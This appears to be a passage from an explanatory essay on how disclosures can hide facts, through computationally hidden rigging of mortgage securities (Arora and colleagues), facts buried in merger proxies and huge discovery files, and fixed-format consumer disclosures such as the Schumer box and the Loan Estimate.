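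That protection depends on the bank selling a single bundle. Arora and colleagues consider a bank that sells many securities at once and chooses which loans go into each. The loans fall into classes, such as mortgages in one state to people with similar credit scores. Half of the loans in good classes default, an unrealistic rate that keeps the sums simple, and all of the loans in bad classes default. Only the bank knows which classes are bad. Each security holds loans from many classes and pays a fixed amount unless too many of its loans default.

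Suppose a bank sells 1,000 securities, each holding 400 loans, one from each of 400 classes. The loans come equally from 5,000 classes, so each class supplies 80. A security without bad loans has 200 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and it fails if more than 230 loans default. Suppose also that 100 of the classes are bad, which makes 8,000 bad loans.

| Where the bad loans go | Securities that fail, out of 1,000 |
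|---|---|
| There are none | 1 |
| 8 in every security | 4 |
| 60 in each of 133 securities, none in the rest | 65 |

Sixty bad loans add 30 defaults to a security's average, which raises that average to the limit, so about half of the 133 securities fail. With larger pools, the bank needs a smaller share of bad loans to make a security fail, because the standard deviation of defaults grows only with the square root of the pool size.

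The arrangement is easier to examine as a graph, with a dot for every class, a dot for every security, and a line wherever a security holds a loan from a class. An honest bank distributes the loans at random, but a bank that concentrates its bad loans creates a patch, here 100 classes and 133 securities, with far more lines than chance would produce. Computer scientists call this patch a planted dense subgraph, and Arora and colleagues call it a booby trap.

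The bank discloses all of these lines. A random graph almost never contains such a dense patch, so a buyer who found one would know that somebody had rigged the securities, even without knowing which classes are bad. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of 100 classes and refuse to buy if any was suspicious, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰ such sets.

### The assumption that nobody can find the patch

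In a market this small, a buyer could expose the bank by comparing all half a million pairs of securities, because two rigged securities have about 60 classes in common and two random ones have about 32. If there were a thousand times as many classes, securities and bad classes, two rigged securities would share 0.06 classes on average and two random ones 0.03, so comparing pairs one by one would reveal almost nothing. Counting how many pairs across the whole market have two classes in common would still expose a bank that rigged this many securities, so it would have to rig fewer.

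Arora and colleagues assume that in large markets a patch can be big enough to cost buyers a lot of money and still go undetected by every method whose running time stays manageable as the market grows. They have no proof, but the best algorithms they knew of failed at the sizes they chose, and cryptographers had proposed basing encryption on a closely related problem.

The paper's assumption is stronger than many summaries suggest. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes finding the patch as an NP-complete problem, which means only that some cases are probably hard. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's four authors, explained in the comments that they had assumed typical cases are hard.

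Arora and colleagues measure the damage as the fall in the average payout when the number of bad classes rises from zero to its maximum and the bank places them as harmfully as it can. In the example, a good class pays half a unit on average, so 100 bad classes cost a buyer of the loans themselves 50 units out of 2,500. The table applies their formulas to the example's sizes. The results are only rough, because the formulas leave out constant factors and apply to markets large enough to hide a patch.

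| What the bank sells | Loss if buyers could check every set | Loss to buyers with real computers |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary CDO claims, which lose value gradually | 0.6 | 6 |
| All-or-nothing securities | 13 | 112 |
| All-or-nothing securities made of other all-or-nothing securities | close to 0 | 1,250 |

Ordinary CDO claims protect a real buyer less than an ideal one, but they're still much safer than the loans themselves. Only all-or-nothing claims leave the buyer worse off than no bundling would. Arora and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing claims are worth studying because a small loss on an ordinary claim can trigger a credit downgrade and a sudden fall in price.

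### What happens when buyers know they cannot check

The table describes buyers who pay as if the bank were honest. Buyers who know about the risk will assume that the securities are rigged and pay less, so the loss moves to the seller. Arora and colleagues work this out with a model by the economist Peter DeMarzo.

Suppose the bank's loans would be worth $100 without bad classes, and buyers know only that up to a fifth of the classes are bad. In this bank's case a tenth are, so the loans are worth $90. The bank needs cash and values each dollar of future payments at 90 cents, so it would gain $9 by selling everything at its true value. But buyers take eagerness to sell as a sign of bad loans. A bank with better loans therefore keeps some of them to show confidence, and in equilibrium it sells the fraction

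(value of what it offers / lowest value buyers think possible)⁻¹⁰.

The exponent comes from the bank's 10 percent preference for cash. If the bank offers the loans themselves, it sells a fraction equal to (90/80)⁻¹⁰, or 31 percent. It gains 10 percent of the $27.70 it sells, or $2.77, which is $6.23 less than the possible $9.

| What the bank offers | Lowest value buyers consider | Value of the offer | Fraction sold | Gain missed |
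|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | $80 | $90 | 31% | $6.23 |
| One claim on the first $80 | $80 | $80 | 100% | $1.00 |
| Many securities, buyers can rule out rigging | $75 | $76 | 88% | $2.34 |
| Many securities, buyers cannot | $60 | $80 | 6% | $8.54 |

In the last row, even a bank that hasn't rigged anything does almost as badly as if it had sold nothing. Arora and colleagues picked the dollar ranges for illustration. Their calculation also assumes that the bank keeps the same share of every security, which they find plausible but couldn't prove is optimal.

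The model leaves out reputation, which might deter a bank from cheating. In their slides *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora and colleagues accept that a good reputation can solve any problem of this kind, but they quote Alan Greenspan's 2008 admission that he had trusted banks' self-interest too much.

No evidence shows that a bank ever hid bad loans in this way. Arora and colleagues say a test on past sales would be difficult, partly because the public has no record of who sold what. The best-known allegation from the crisis was simpler. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against a security called Abacus help choose the mortgages behind it. The two banks that bought Abacus didn't know this and lost almost $1 billion within months. Better computers wouldn't have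 helped them, because Goldman hadn't disclosed how it picked the mortgages.

### Proving that a portfolio is honest

A buyer who found a dense patch could show it to a court, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the bank is honest. Nobody knows a short proof that a graph contains no dense patch. Unraveling therefore breaks down even if every buyer is rational and suspicious, because honest sellers have no such proof to show them.

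Waiting to see which loans default may not reveal a patch either. The bad classes are obvious afterwards if every loan in them defaults, but not if default rates range from 20 to 80 percent in good classes and from 50 to 80 percent in bad ones. Half of the good classes then look just like bad ones, and Arora and colleagues give reasons to think that finding the patch could remain hard. The contract could make the seller pay a fine if anybody ever found a patch, but an honest seller might then have to pay too, because banks choose loans under many practical constraints and might create a patch without knowing it.

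Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes requiring the seller to use a published graph that mathematicians have proved to contain no dense patch, instead of choosing its own. The seller could still assign assets to positions, but no assignment would concentrate the bad assets much. Buyers would only need to check that the seller had used the right graph, which is easy.

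The graphs he uses are called expanders, because any small group of assets in them appears in almost as many different securities as possible. For example, 50 bad assets that each appear in 40 securities make 2,000 appearances. If the graph guarantees that any 50 assets appear in at least 1,900 different securities, then at least 1,800 securities contain exactly one bad asset, wherever the seller puts the bad assets. The seller can rearrange only the remaining 200 appearances, so placement can shift at most a tenth of the value that the bad assets destroy.

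A seller can manipulate random assignment, though it sounds simpler. A seller who derives the assignment from, say, the current time can try many different times and ways of numbering the assets, then keep the most profitable result. Zuckerman's guarantee rules this out. It also covers assets that all depend on a common factor such as the state of the housing market, whereas the basic model of Arora and colleagues treats asset classes as independent.

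The method limits the harm from placing bad assets cleverly, but buyers still bear the cost of the bad assets. It doesn't cover securities made of other securities, where Arora and colleagues found the largest losses. It also works only for enormous markets. With a million assets and a million securities, Zuckerman's formula gives a useful limit only if there is a single bad asset. He notes that most random graphs would do better, but that it seems hard to verify this for any particular one. In their slides, Arora and colleagues sketch a different approach, which replaces the simple count of defaults with a formula that takes many more bad loans to trigger, so the seller would need a patch dense enough for buyers to find.

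### How firm the assumption looks

Nobody has proved or refuted the assumption, and the strongest recent evidence doesn't directly support it because it covers only patches smaller than those Arora and colleagues assume. In *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph*, Jones, Potechin and colleagues (2023) studied a powerful general technique that can reproduce the best known algorithm for the problem. They proved that the technique can't efficiently find a planted patch in the range where theorists expected the problem to be hard, as long as the patch includes no more dots than the square root of the total, or 1,000 in a graph of a million. Above that size, methods based on a graph's overall structure can succeed where the older theory predicted failure. Arora and colleagues chose their sizes to defeat the methods of this kind that they knew.

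Some planted patches are easy to find. Levinas and Louzoun (2022), in *Planted Dense Subgraphs in Dense Random Graphs Can Be Recovered using Graph-based Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to find patches whose size was about the square root of the number of dots in the graph. For the most-studied kind of patch, the network did about as well as the best existing methods. Their graphs were very dense, typically with lines between half of all pairs of dots, whereas each security in a large market would hold loans from only a tiny fraction of the classes.

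Even if the assumption is true, it describes what happens as markets grow without limit, so it may not show how hard the search is in a real market. Keith Irwin, commenting on the CITP post, pointed out that the paper didn't calculate how long the search would take for CDOs of the size that banks actually sold. Barak conceded that he and his coauthors hadn't studied real products. He added that market participants didn't use the best algorithms, but relied on simulations that would miss a planted patch.

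### Information that a reader can use

The standard measure of information, from Claude Shannon's theory, is how much a message reduces uncertainty for a reader who can do any calculation. By that measure, the factoring contract is as informative as one that prints the factors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same point about encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy, which contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense but are useless to anybody who can't decode them.

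Their alternative starts with a reader who has to predict a fact *Y*, and a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. A prediction that gives the truth a probability *p* scores −log₂ *p* bits of uncertainty, so an even guess between two possibilities scores one bit and a confident correct answer scores zero. H(*Y*) is the lowest average score the reader can achieve without the document *X*, and H(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest with it, using only methods in *V*. The usable information is the difference:

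I(*X* → *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose the two possible pairs of last digits in the factoring contract are equally likely. A reader with unlimited computing power gets one bit from the contract, while a real reader gets none until the seller prints the factors, and then also gets one bit. Calculation can never add Shannon information to a message, but it can add usable information by putting the message into a form the reader can use. If *V* includes every possible method, usable information equals Shannon information.

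Adding a budget to this formula gives a definition of extraction cost. The definition combines Xu and colleagues' measure with the economists' idea of costly reading, and it isn't an established one in either field. Let *B* be the time, money or computation that a receiver can spend, and let I*_B_* be the usable information within that budget. The gap at budget *B* is

G(*B*) = I*_∞_* − I*_B_*,

where I*_∞_* is what an unlimited reader would learn. The extraction cost of the fact is the smallest budget that brings the gap below some tolerance, such as a tenth of a bit.

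Suppose the 100-clause insurance policy in the earlier example is as likely as not to contain a flood exclusion. A buyer who checks clauses at random gains 0.03 bits of information from checking five, 0.31 from 50, 0.76 from 90 and the full bit from all 100. She learns more with every extra hour of reading, so a rule that gives buyers more time would help. The buyer of the factoring contract learns nothing even after a thousand hours, so only a change in the document or the product will close her information gap.

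### Testing the definition

Under this definition, a document's extraction cost depends on the reader's budget. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured this difference between readers on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They had one language model decide whether to select each product, then measured how well a second model could predict the decision from the listing. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, listings became more informative about these decisions by 0.143 bits, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. In a study with people, the information that humans could use changed little or not at all. The listings may have changed for many reasons, and the measure concerns a model's choices, which may have little to do with product quality. But the study shows that texts can become more useful to one kind of reader while staying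 about as useful to another.

The budget should also include help that the receiver can afford. A saver who can't value a structured product alone might pay an adviser €50 to do it, so the extraction cost is at most €50. But no adviser can factor the 1,000-digit number. A judge in an AI debate is also a receiver with a budget, because they have limited time to choose between two systems' arguments.

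A sender can hide a fact without knowing it. The seller of the factoring contract knows the factors, but a bank might create a dense patch by accident, and the insurer's staff may never have noticed that their best-performing letter hides the price increase. The gap is the same size whether or not anybody intended it, so a high extraction cost is not evidence of bad intent. Frey and Ethayarajh also define their concept by its effect, and they include changes that sellers copied from each other or made by chance.

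Extraction cost is also high for subjects that are merely difficult, which is a weakness if the aim is to identify concealment. A patient would need enormous effort to understand the ulcer doctor's research, even though the doctor hides nothing. Identifying concealment also requires comparing the document the sender supplied with the clearest truthful one it could have supplied for about the same effort, though this comparison isn't an established one either. The seller of the factoring contract could remove almost all of the reader's work by printing one more line, and the landlord could move the renewal clause to page one, but the doctor can remove very little. Bushee, Gow and Taylor's benchmark for earnings calls serves a similar purpose.

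Even when an honest bank pools its mortgage loans at random, buyers of the resulting securities cannot rule out rigging, and rewording the prospectus would not change that. The bank could spare them the problem only by selling a different product, such as a single bundle or securities built on a published graph.

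## Merger documents and litigation files: facts buried in volume

Shareholders voting on a merger face an easier calculation than buyers of mortgage securities. The company must state the important facts in a proxy statement, which it sends them before the vote, and anyone who reads all of it carefully will find those facts. But many shareholders won't read it all, so under the buried-facts doctrine, American courts can treat a true disclosure as inadequate if the company has hidden it in the document. Judges face a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit gives the other a million pages.

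### How important a fact has to be

A company can be held liable for hiding or omitting a fact only if the fact is material. The U.S. Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC and put five nominees on its board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of all TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued because the proxy statement omitted, among other things, the positions that National's president and executive vice president held at TSC.

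The appeals court had defined a material fact as any fact that a reasonable shareholder might consider important. The Supreme Court replaced "might" with "would". Under its standard, a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when deciding how to vote, even if it wouldn't have changed their vote.

Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that under the lower standard, managers afraid of lawsuits over small omissions might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Suppose a company has five facts that most shareholders would care about and 300 that a few might. Under the appeals court's definition, its lawyers would print all 305. A shareholder who had time to read only 20 of them, picked at random, would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing any particular one of the five. Under the Supreme Court's definition, the lawyers could leave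 out the other 300.

Courts still apply the materiality standard to new questions. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Sodha v. Golubowski* in August 2025 that a company going public must disclose what has happened since its last quarterly figures if the news is material. The Second Circuit uses the same test, but the First Circuit has used a different one for almost 30 years.

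### When a disclosed fact counts as buried

In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), the Third Circuit described how a company can bury a fact in a very long document or scatter the pieces so that a reasonable shareholder won't put them together. Members of the family that founded the largest American ladder manufacturer had sold their shares back to the company. They claimed that the relatives who ran it had concealed that they were seriously considering selling the business. In a later deal, shareholders received nearly $2,500 per share.

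The test for scattered facts comes from an earlier case, *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc* (Judge Wald, 1986), about the takeover of a bank holding company by three Middle Eastern investors. By 1982 the investors controlled 95 percent of the votes and wanted to buy out the remaining Class A shares for $28 each. The buyout needed the approval of two-thirds of those shares, and holders of 70.6 percent approved. Irving Kas sued because two of the company's directors, Clark Clifford and Robert Altman, were also the investors' lawyers and held senior posts in the investors' companies.

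Wald agreed that these ties were material, since shareholders who knew about them would look harder at the directors' recommendation. But the company had disclosed them. Its proxy statement covered Altman at the bottom of page 14, Clifford near the top of page 15, their law firm's work for the investors on page 16, and their posts in the subsidiary created for the merger on page 20. It listed Clifford as chairman and Altman as president of the investors' holding company only in the annexes.

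Kas argued that the company had scattered some of these facts and buried others. Wald said such a claim required "some conceivable danger" that a reasonable shareholder would fail to see how the facts fitted together and what they meant, and she found none. The company had listed its ten directors alphabetically. Putting Clifford and Altman together would have broken up the list and obscured that at least half of the ten had links to the investors. Even without reading the annexes, a shareholder would know that the two men were very close to the buyers.

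Wald took more seriously the complaint that page 8 didn't name Clifford and Altman as the buyer's "representatives" who had agreed on the $28 price with the largest Class A shareholder. She wrote that this would clearly have been a material omission if the company hadn't disclosed the two men's role in the merger elsewhere. Her reasoning assumes that shareholders read the whole document, and she cited no evidence of how many did.

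Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, adopted the doctrine from the federal courts in 1985. *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) traced how the state's Court of Chancery had applied it since. The table also includes the 1977 federal case that the Delaware court cited to illustrate the doctrine's purpose.

| Case | Where the company or its adviser put the fact | Ruling |
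|---|---|---|
| *Blanchette* (1977, federal) | The prospectus described the shares' voting rules in its summary and main text. A footnote on the next-to-last page mentioned that the rules were no longer valid. | Misleading |
| *Weingarden v. Meenan Oil* (1985) | Recent grants of stock options were on pages 30 and 31. | Adequate |
| *TCG Securities v. Southern Union* (1990) | A pending lawsuit was in a footnote, and also in an attached annual report with cross-references to it. | Adequate |
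| *Cinerama v. Technicolor* (1991) | Each director's exact shareholding was in an exhibit. | Adequate |
| *Columbia Pipeline* (March 7, 2017) | Goldman Sachs, the seller's adviser, had reported its stake in the buyer in its own 319-page filing. | Adequate |
| *Vento v. Curry* (March 22, 2017) | Shareholders could estimate an adviser's fee only by combining figures from two filings. | Inadequate, and the court halted the vote |

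A footnote was enough in *TCG* but not in *Blanchette*, because the *Blanchette* footnote reversed what the company had told readers at the front. Readers who had just read the voting rules had no reason to search the financial statements for a note saying those rules were void. In *Cinerama*, the main document had already disclosed the directors' agreement to sell their shares, and the judge thought that anyone who wanted the exact numbers would naturally turn to the exhibits. Both rulings fit the insurance example, in which a buyer can find the exclusion with one search for "flood" if they think to look for it.

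In *Vento*, shareholders would also have had to do some arithmetic. One filing listed $14.025 million in financing fees. About 100 pages into another, filed a few months earlier, the company reported that an affiliate of its adviser was providing 40 percent of the loans. The company argued that shareholders could work out from the two figures that the affiliate would get about $5.6 million. The judge replied that they could reasonably expect to find an adviser's possible conflicts "in plain English in one place". Goldman's stake raised less concern because Goldman owned more of its client than of the buyer, so its investments gave it no reason to favour the buyer.

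### Whether facts in other documents count

Courts judge an omission against the "total mix" of information available to shareholders, so a company that is sued can argue that it disclosed the missing fact in another document. International Paper tried this in a dispute over its 1992 annual meeting. A church that owned shares had proposed that the company adopt a set of environmental principles. The board opposed the proposal in the proxy statement and said the company was at the forefront of environmental protection. The proposal got less than 6 percent of the votes.

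A union that owned 25 shares had sued the month before the meeting. International Paper had pleaded guilty to five felonies, some of which involved falsifying environmental reports, and paid the second-largest fine ever imposed for violating hazardous-waste laws. It faced 43 lawsuits over the pollution of three rivers in Mississippi alone, and the Environmental Protection Agency was trying to bar it from federal contracts for three years. The board had mentioned none of this in the proxy statement. The company argued that shareholders could have learned enough from its annual report, its 10-K and the press.

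The Second Circuit rejected all three in its 1993 ruling, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Paperworkers International Union v. International Paper Co* (1994). The company had found only eight news articles, seven of them published more than six months before the proxy statement. It had filed the 10-K with the SEC but hadn't sent it to shareholders. Shareholders could have learned that the 10-K existed only by following a general reference on page 2 of the proxy statement to the annual report and then reading the inside of that report's back cover, which didn't suggest that the 10-K contained more about the environment.

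The company had sent shareholders the annual report, which mentioned the guilty pleas and the fine. But that passage came some 20 pages after a cheerful section on the environment, between sections on accounting changes and inflation. The judges called it a close question whether the company had buried this information, but they didn't have to answer it, because even a reader who found the passage wouldn't have learned that the crimes were felonies. They upheld an order for a new vote and allowed the church to describe the ruling in its statement to shareholders.

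The 10-K would probably have counted for more if the dispute had been about the share price, because analysts can trade on its bad news and move the price. Shareholders deciding how to vote can't learn a missing fact from those trades.

### Half-truths and a doctrine that lawyers seldom use

International Paper lost because of what it left out, although the order in which it presented the rest made matters worse. A half-truth, in legal terms, is a statement that is true as far as it goes but misleading because it omits a material fact. A buried fact is disclosed, but readers are unlikely to find or understand it. *Blanchette* comes close to being both, since the company misled readers in the main text and put the correction where they wouldn't look.

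Langevoort's *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (2025) gives the Supreme Court's example of a seller who tells a buyer about two roads planned near a property but not about a third that might cut through it. The Court applied the idea to companies in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and in 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a sulphur limit that undermined the market for it. Investors said the company had to discuss this threat in its reports and hadn't. When the company announced the effect on its business in 2018, its shares fell by 41 percent.

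The Court ruled unanimously that private investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main antifraud rule, even if the SEC required the disclosure, but can sue over half-truths. Langevoort objects that the line is artificial. A company that fills in the section on known trends and lists two of them implies that there isn't a third, just as the seller does with the roads. How a company describes a fact can also matter when the fact is favourable. *M&A Disclosure* (2025), on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports that in March 2025 the Ninth Circuit revived a claim over what the software company Avalara told shareholders about a voting adviser's recommendation of its merger.

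Greco calls the buried-facts doctrine "seldom-invoked" without explaining why. Several reasons seem likely. The doctrine applies only when a material fact is fully disclosed yet still hidden. If any important detail is missing, it is simpler to sue over the omission, and judges can then leave the question of burial open, as they did with International Paper. The Delaware judge in *TCG* refused to set a fixed rule on placement, so lawyers can't easily predict whether they will win. Investors who sue together over a fall in the share price usually rely on a presumption that the price reflects public information, which makes it awkward to argue that the market overlooked a page in a public filing.

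Shareholders may also run out of time to sue before anyone finds the fact. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Proxy Dissemination Starts Laches Clock For Disclosure Claims* (2026) covers *Reilly v. Horn*, a May 2026 ruling against shareholders who sued more than three years after a proxy statement went out. The court counted from the day the company sent the document, so a reader who discovers a buried fact in the fourth year has little protection.

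Companies can also gain in court by releasing bad news together with other news. Langevoort cites research by Barbara Bliss, Frank Partnoy and Michael Furchtgott on companies that correct an earlier misstatement. When companies release the correction with other information, courts dismiss more of the lawsuits against them and settlements are smaller, because judges can't easily tell which item moved the share price.

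### Organizing documents in a civil lawsuit

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Because the side receiving the documents has a lawyer and has asked for something specific, a court can require the other side to organize them to match the request.

In an early case, *Kozlowski v. Sears* (1976), a boy whose pyjamas had caught fire sued the retailer and asked for its records of similar accidents. Sears replied that it filed complaints by customer name, so it would have to search them all to find the ones about burning nightwear. The judge ruled that a company couldn't use its own inadequate filing system as an excuse for not producing records.

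Four years later the federal courts changed Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, after an American Bar Association committee reported that some lawyers were deliberately mixing critical documents with others to obscure them. Under the amended rule, the sender must either produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organize and label them to match the categories in the request. Since 2006 the rule has also covered electronic files. Unless the other side asks for a particular form, the sender must produce these files as it ordinarily keeps them or in a reasonably usable form.

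The first option leaves room for abuse, since a company with chaotic archives can hand them over as they are. Judges can impose penalties. In *Branhaven v. BeefTek* (2013), a federal judge in Maryland ordered payment of legal costts after a plaintiff delivered more than 100,000 pages shortly before witnesses were due to testify, in a form its opponent couldn't readily search. The same year, in *Stooksbury v. Ross*, the Sixth Circuit upheld a default judgment (a loss without a trial) against defendants whose misconduct included dumping tens of thousands of disorganized pages on the other side.

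### Enormous files in criminal cases

Prosecutors have a stricter duty. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), they must disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, whether or not the defence asks for it. Many do this by opening their whole file to the defence, which raises the question of whether a document counts as disclosed if the defence doesn't have time to find it.

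Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, challenged his fraud conviction in the Fifth Circuit over the prosecution's file, which ran to several hundred million pages. He argued that prosecutors had never pointed him to a single favourable document in it, and that scores of lawyers working around the clock would have needed several years to read it. *USA v. Jeffrey Skilling* (2009) upheld the general rule that prosecutors needn't direct a defendant to helpful evidence within a larger mass. The judges noted that the prosecutors had made the file searchable, supplied indexes and picked out a set of "hot documents", including some that might help Skilling. They also noted that the prosecutors were in no better position than Skilling to find anything else.

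The court named three situations that could change the answer, all of which it thought would point to bad faith. Prosecutors may not pad a file with pointless material to frustrate the defence, or hide a document they know to be favourable in the hope that nobody finds it. A file that is "unduly onerous to access" might also raise a problem. A prosecutor who acts in good faith but hands over a file too large to read is harder to fault, although the defendant is no better off.

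Trial judges have disagreed about whether prosecutors can hand over a huge file and leave the defense to find the evidence that helps it. In *United States v. Hsia* (1998), a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that they could not do this with 600,000 documents, which would take a lawyer about five years of full-time work to read at one minute each. Later judges in the same court followed this ruling for about 3.5 million pages in 2020 and for terabytes of data in 2022. But a New York judge rejected a complaint about a large database in 2011 because both sides could search it equally well, according to *United States v. Ohle III* (2011), a case note by the law firm K&L Gates.

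People with equal access to a database may not be equally able to search it. K&L Gates' *United States v. Salyer* (2010) summarizes a case in which a California judge recognized this and ordered prosecutors to identify the evidence favourable to the defendant, because of the size of the file and the defendant's circumstances. The defendant was in jail awaiting trial, with a small legal team and no company or parallel civil lawsuit to help him find evidence. Such constraints determine how much a reader can search, and so whether they can find a fact. Snell & Wilmer (2013), another law firm, quotes the judge's observation that "a duty to disclose may be unfulfilled by disclosing too much".

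Kim's *Buried in Plain Sight* (2026), a survey for the magazine *Criminal Legal News*, identifies two weaknesses in the rulings that favour defendants. The rulings come from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them, and they require prosecutors to identify only the evidence they already know is favourable. Prosecutors know less about what is in a larger file, so its size can excuse them for not looking.

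### Searching instead of reading

Paper files made the difficulty of review more obvious to judges. The Justice Department's *Pelullo v. United States* brief describes a Miami warehouse from which agents took 904 boxes and 114 file cabinets of disorganized and often mislabelled records. Reading them would clearly take months. Once a file is searchable, judges have a reason to think that a competent lawyer can find what matters, and the dispute shifts from the number of pages to their format.

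A 2025 dispute shows why that form matters. Kim reports that defence lawyers complained of receiving more than 60 million pages that they could not search or navigate with an index. A magistrate judge accepted the prosecutors' assurance that the files were searchable and denied the lawyers' request. The lawyers challenged the ruling in April 2025, but presidential pardons ended the case in January 2026.

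Judge Emmet Sullivan's *Standing Brady Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which applies in his criminal cases, requires prosecutors to produce evidence in a "readily usable form", either as they keep it in the usual course of business or clearly organized and labelled. This requirement is similar to Rule 34 in civil cases. Any summary must also be detailed enough for the defence to judge whether the underlying information might be useful. The order doesn't require prosecutors to mark which documents help the defendant.

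A search finds only what somebody thinks to look for, so lawyers also use computer-assisted review. A person labels a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software ranks the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones. A federal judge in New York approved the method for a civil lawsuit in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and it has since become common.

In a criminal case, how prosecutors set up the software that ranks their documents affects what they learn about their own file. Suppose they have a million documents and train the software on examples of false invoices. A hotel receipt that places the defendant in another city looks nothing like a false invoice, so it might rank 700,000th. If the team reads only the top 50,000, nobody sees the receipt, even though nobody is hiding it. The same software might rank it near the top if trained on documents that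 would help the defence. Jason Hartline, Rebecca Wexler and colleagues tested this with simulations on artificial data in a 2026 study that Kim describes. They found that the same system can bury favourable evidence or reveal it, depending on its settings.

Courts haven't settled whether prosecutors violate *Brady* when their files contain evidence favourable to the defence that no one knows about. Hartline and colleagues argue that they do, and propose running the review software a second time to look for such evidence. Prosecutors don't ordinarily disclose how they trained the software or where they stopped reading. New Jersey's Supreme Court has required more openness about facial recognition software, holding in *State v. Miles* (2026) that a fair trial will in most cases require disclosure of at least which tool police used, its error rates, the photograph they searched with and the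 matches it returned.

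## Credit-card boxes, food labels and all-in prices: disclosure made to be read quickly

Shoppers hardly ever look at the terms of what they buy. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a study of more than 90,000 American households in which only one or two of every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. Lawmakers have responded by requiring disclosures short enough to read at a glance, in a layout the seller can't change.

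### The credit-card box

Credit-card offers in the United States come with a small table of rates and fees, often called the Schumer box after Charles Schumer, the congressman who promoted it. The *Fair Credit and Charge Card Disclosure Act of 1988* required card issuers to state in the table their interest rates as annual percentage rates (APRs), their fees for holding the card or making purchases with it, and the method they used to calculate the balance on which they charged interest. They also had to state the grace period, which is the time a customer has to repay purchases before interest starts.

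The table had to be in a "conspicuous and prominent location" on or with the application, with a clear heading for each item. Congress left the order and most of the wording to the Federal Reserve. Issuers also had to disclose fees for late payments, cash advances and going over the credit limit, but not necessarily in the table.

Regulators have revised the box several times. The Federal Reserve's *Truth in Lending* (2000) rule put the APR for purchases in 18-point type, a quarter of an inch high, and added the rates for cash advances and balance transfers to the table. Another Federal Reserve rule (2009) changed the format, timing and content of the main card disclosures. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now runs the rules, and its current version, *§ 1026.60 Credit and charge card applications and solicitations*, requires at least 16-point type for the purchase rate. Late fees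 and cash-advance fees are now inside the table, with the amounts in bold, and the balance method has moved to just below it.

The current rule also limits the table to items it requires or permits, so an issuer can't fill the table with charges for replacing a lost card or copying a statement. If the interest rate follows the prime rate, the issuer must say so, but the table can't include the current prime rate or the margin added to it.

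### Why the layout is fixed

The box can contain only the items on a fixed list, so a bank cannot surround an unattractive fee with other facts there, as it could in Persson's model. The bank can still print "low monthly payments" in larger type next to the box.

A fixed position makes a fact easier to find. The insurance buyer who checked clauses at random could easily miss the flood exclusion. If the late fee is always in a row with the same heading, a credit-card customer needs to check only that row in each offer. Issuers can usually leave out a row that doesn't apply, but if a card has no grace period, they must say so. This helps customers who wouldn't have noticed a missing row.

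The figures also have to be in comparable units. Suppose one card charges 0.049 percent a day, another 1.45 percent a month and a third 17.6 percent a year. The second is the cheapest, at 17.4 percent a year, but few people would see that. The rule therefore bans daily and monthly rates from the table. An issuer that charges $10 a month for the account must also print $120 a year, and only the $120 is in bold. A similar rule would have required the gym with the $4.90 weekly price to print the annual price too.

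The most useful figure is usually the total, but a credit card has no single total because the cost depends on how much the customer owes. A card with a $60 annual fee and a 14 percent rate costs $200 a year for somebody who owes $1,000 throughout, and $480 for somebody who owes $3,000. A card with no fee and an 18 percent rate costs them $180 and $540. The box helps both customers work out these totals, but it can't show which card is cheaper for each of them.

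### Mortgage forms and investment summaries

A mortgage's cost is more predictable, so its disclosure form can show more of the total. Since October 2015, American lenders have had to send most applicants a three-page Loan Estimate within three business days. It merged two overlapping forms required by separate laws. The first page gives the loan amount, interest rate, monthly payment and cash needed at closing, and a later page shows what the borrower will have paid after five years. At least three business days before closing, the borrower gets a five-page Closing Disclosure with a similar layout, so that changes are easy to spot. When the CFPB tested the forms on 858 people, those using the new forms answered about 29 percent more questions correctly than those using the old ones.

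Since 1998 the SEC has required companies to write the cover, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and no legal jargon. The rule doesn't shorten the rest of the prospectus, so Loughran and McDonald's advice to worry less about style and more about length applies here too.

In 2009 the SEC allowed mutual funds to give investors a summary prospectus of a few pages, with the contents in a fixed order and the fees near the front. John Beshears, James Choi and colleagues tested such a summary in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2009). They asked Harvard staff to choose among real funds and paid them according to how the funds performed. People who received only the summary spent less time on the decision but chose similar funds and were no better at avoiding high fees.

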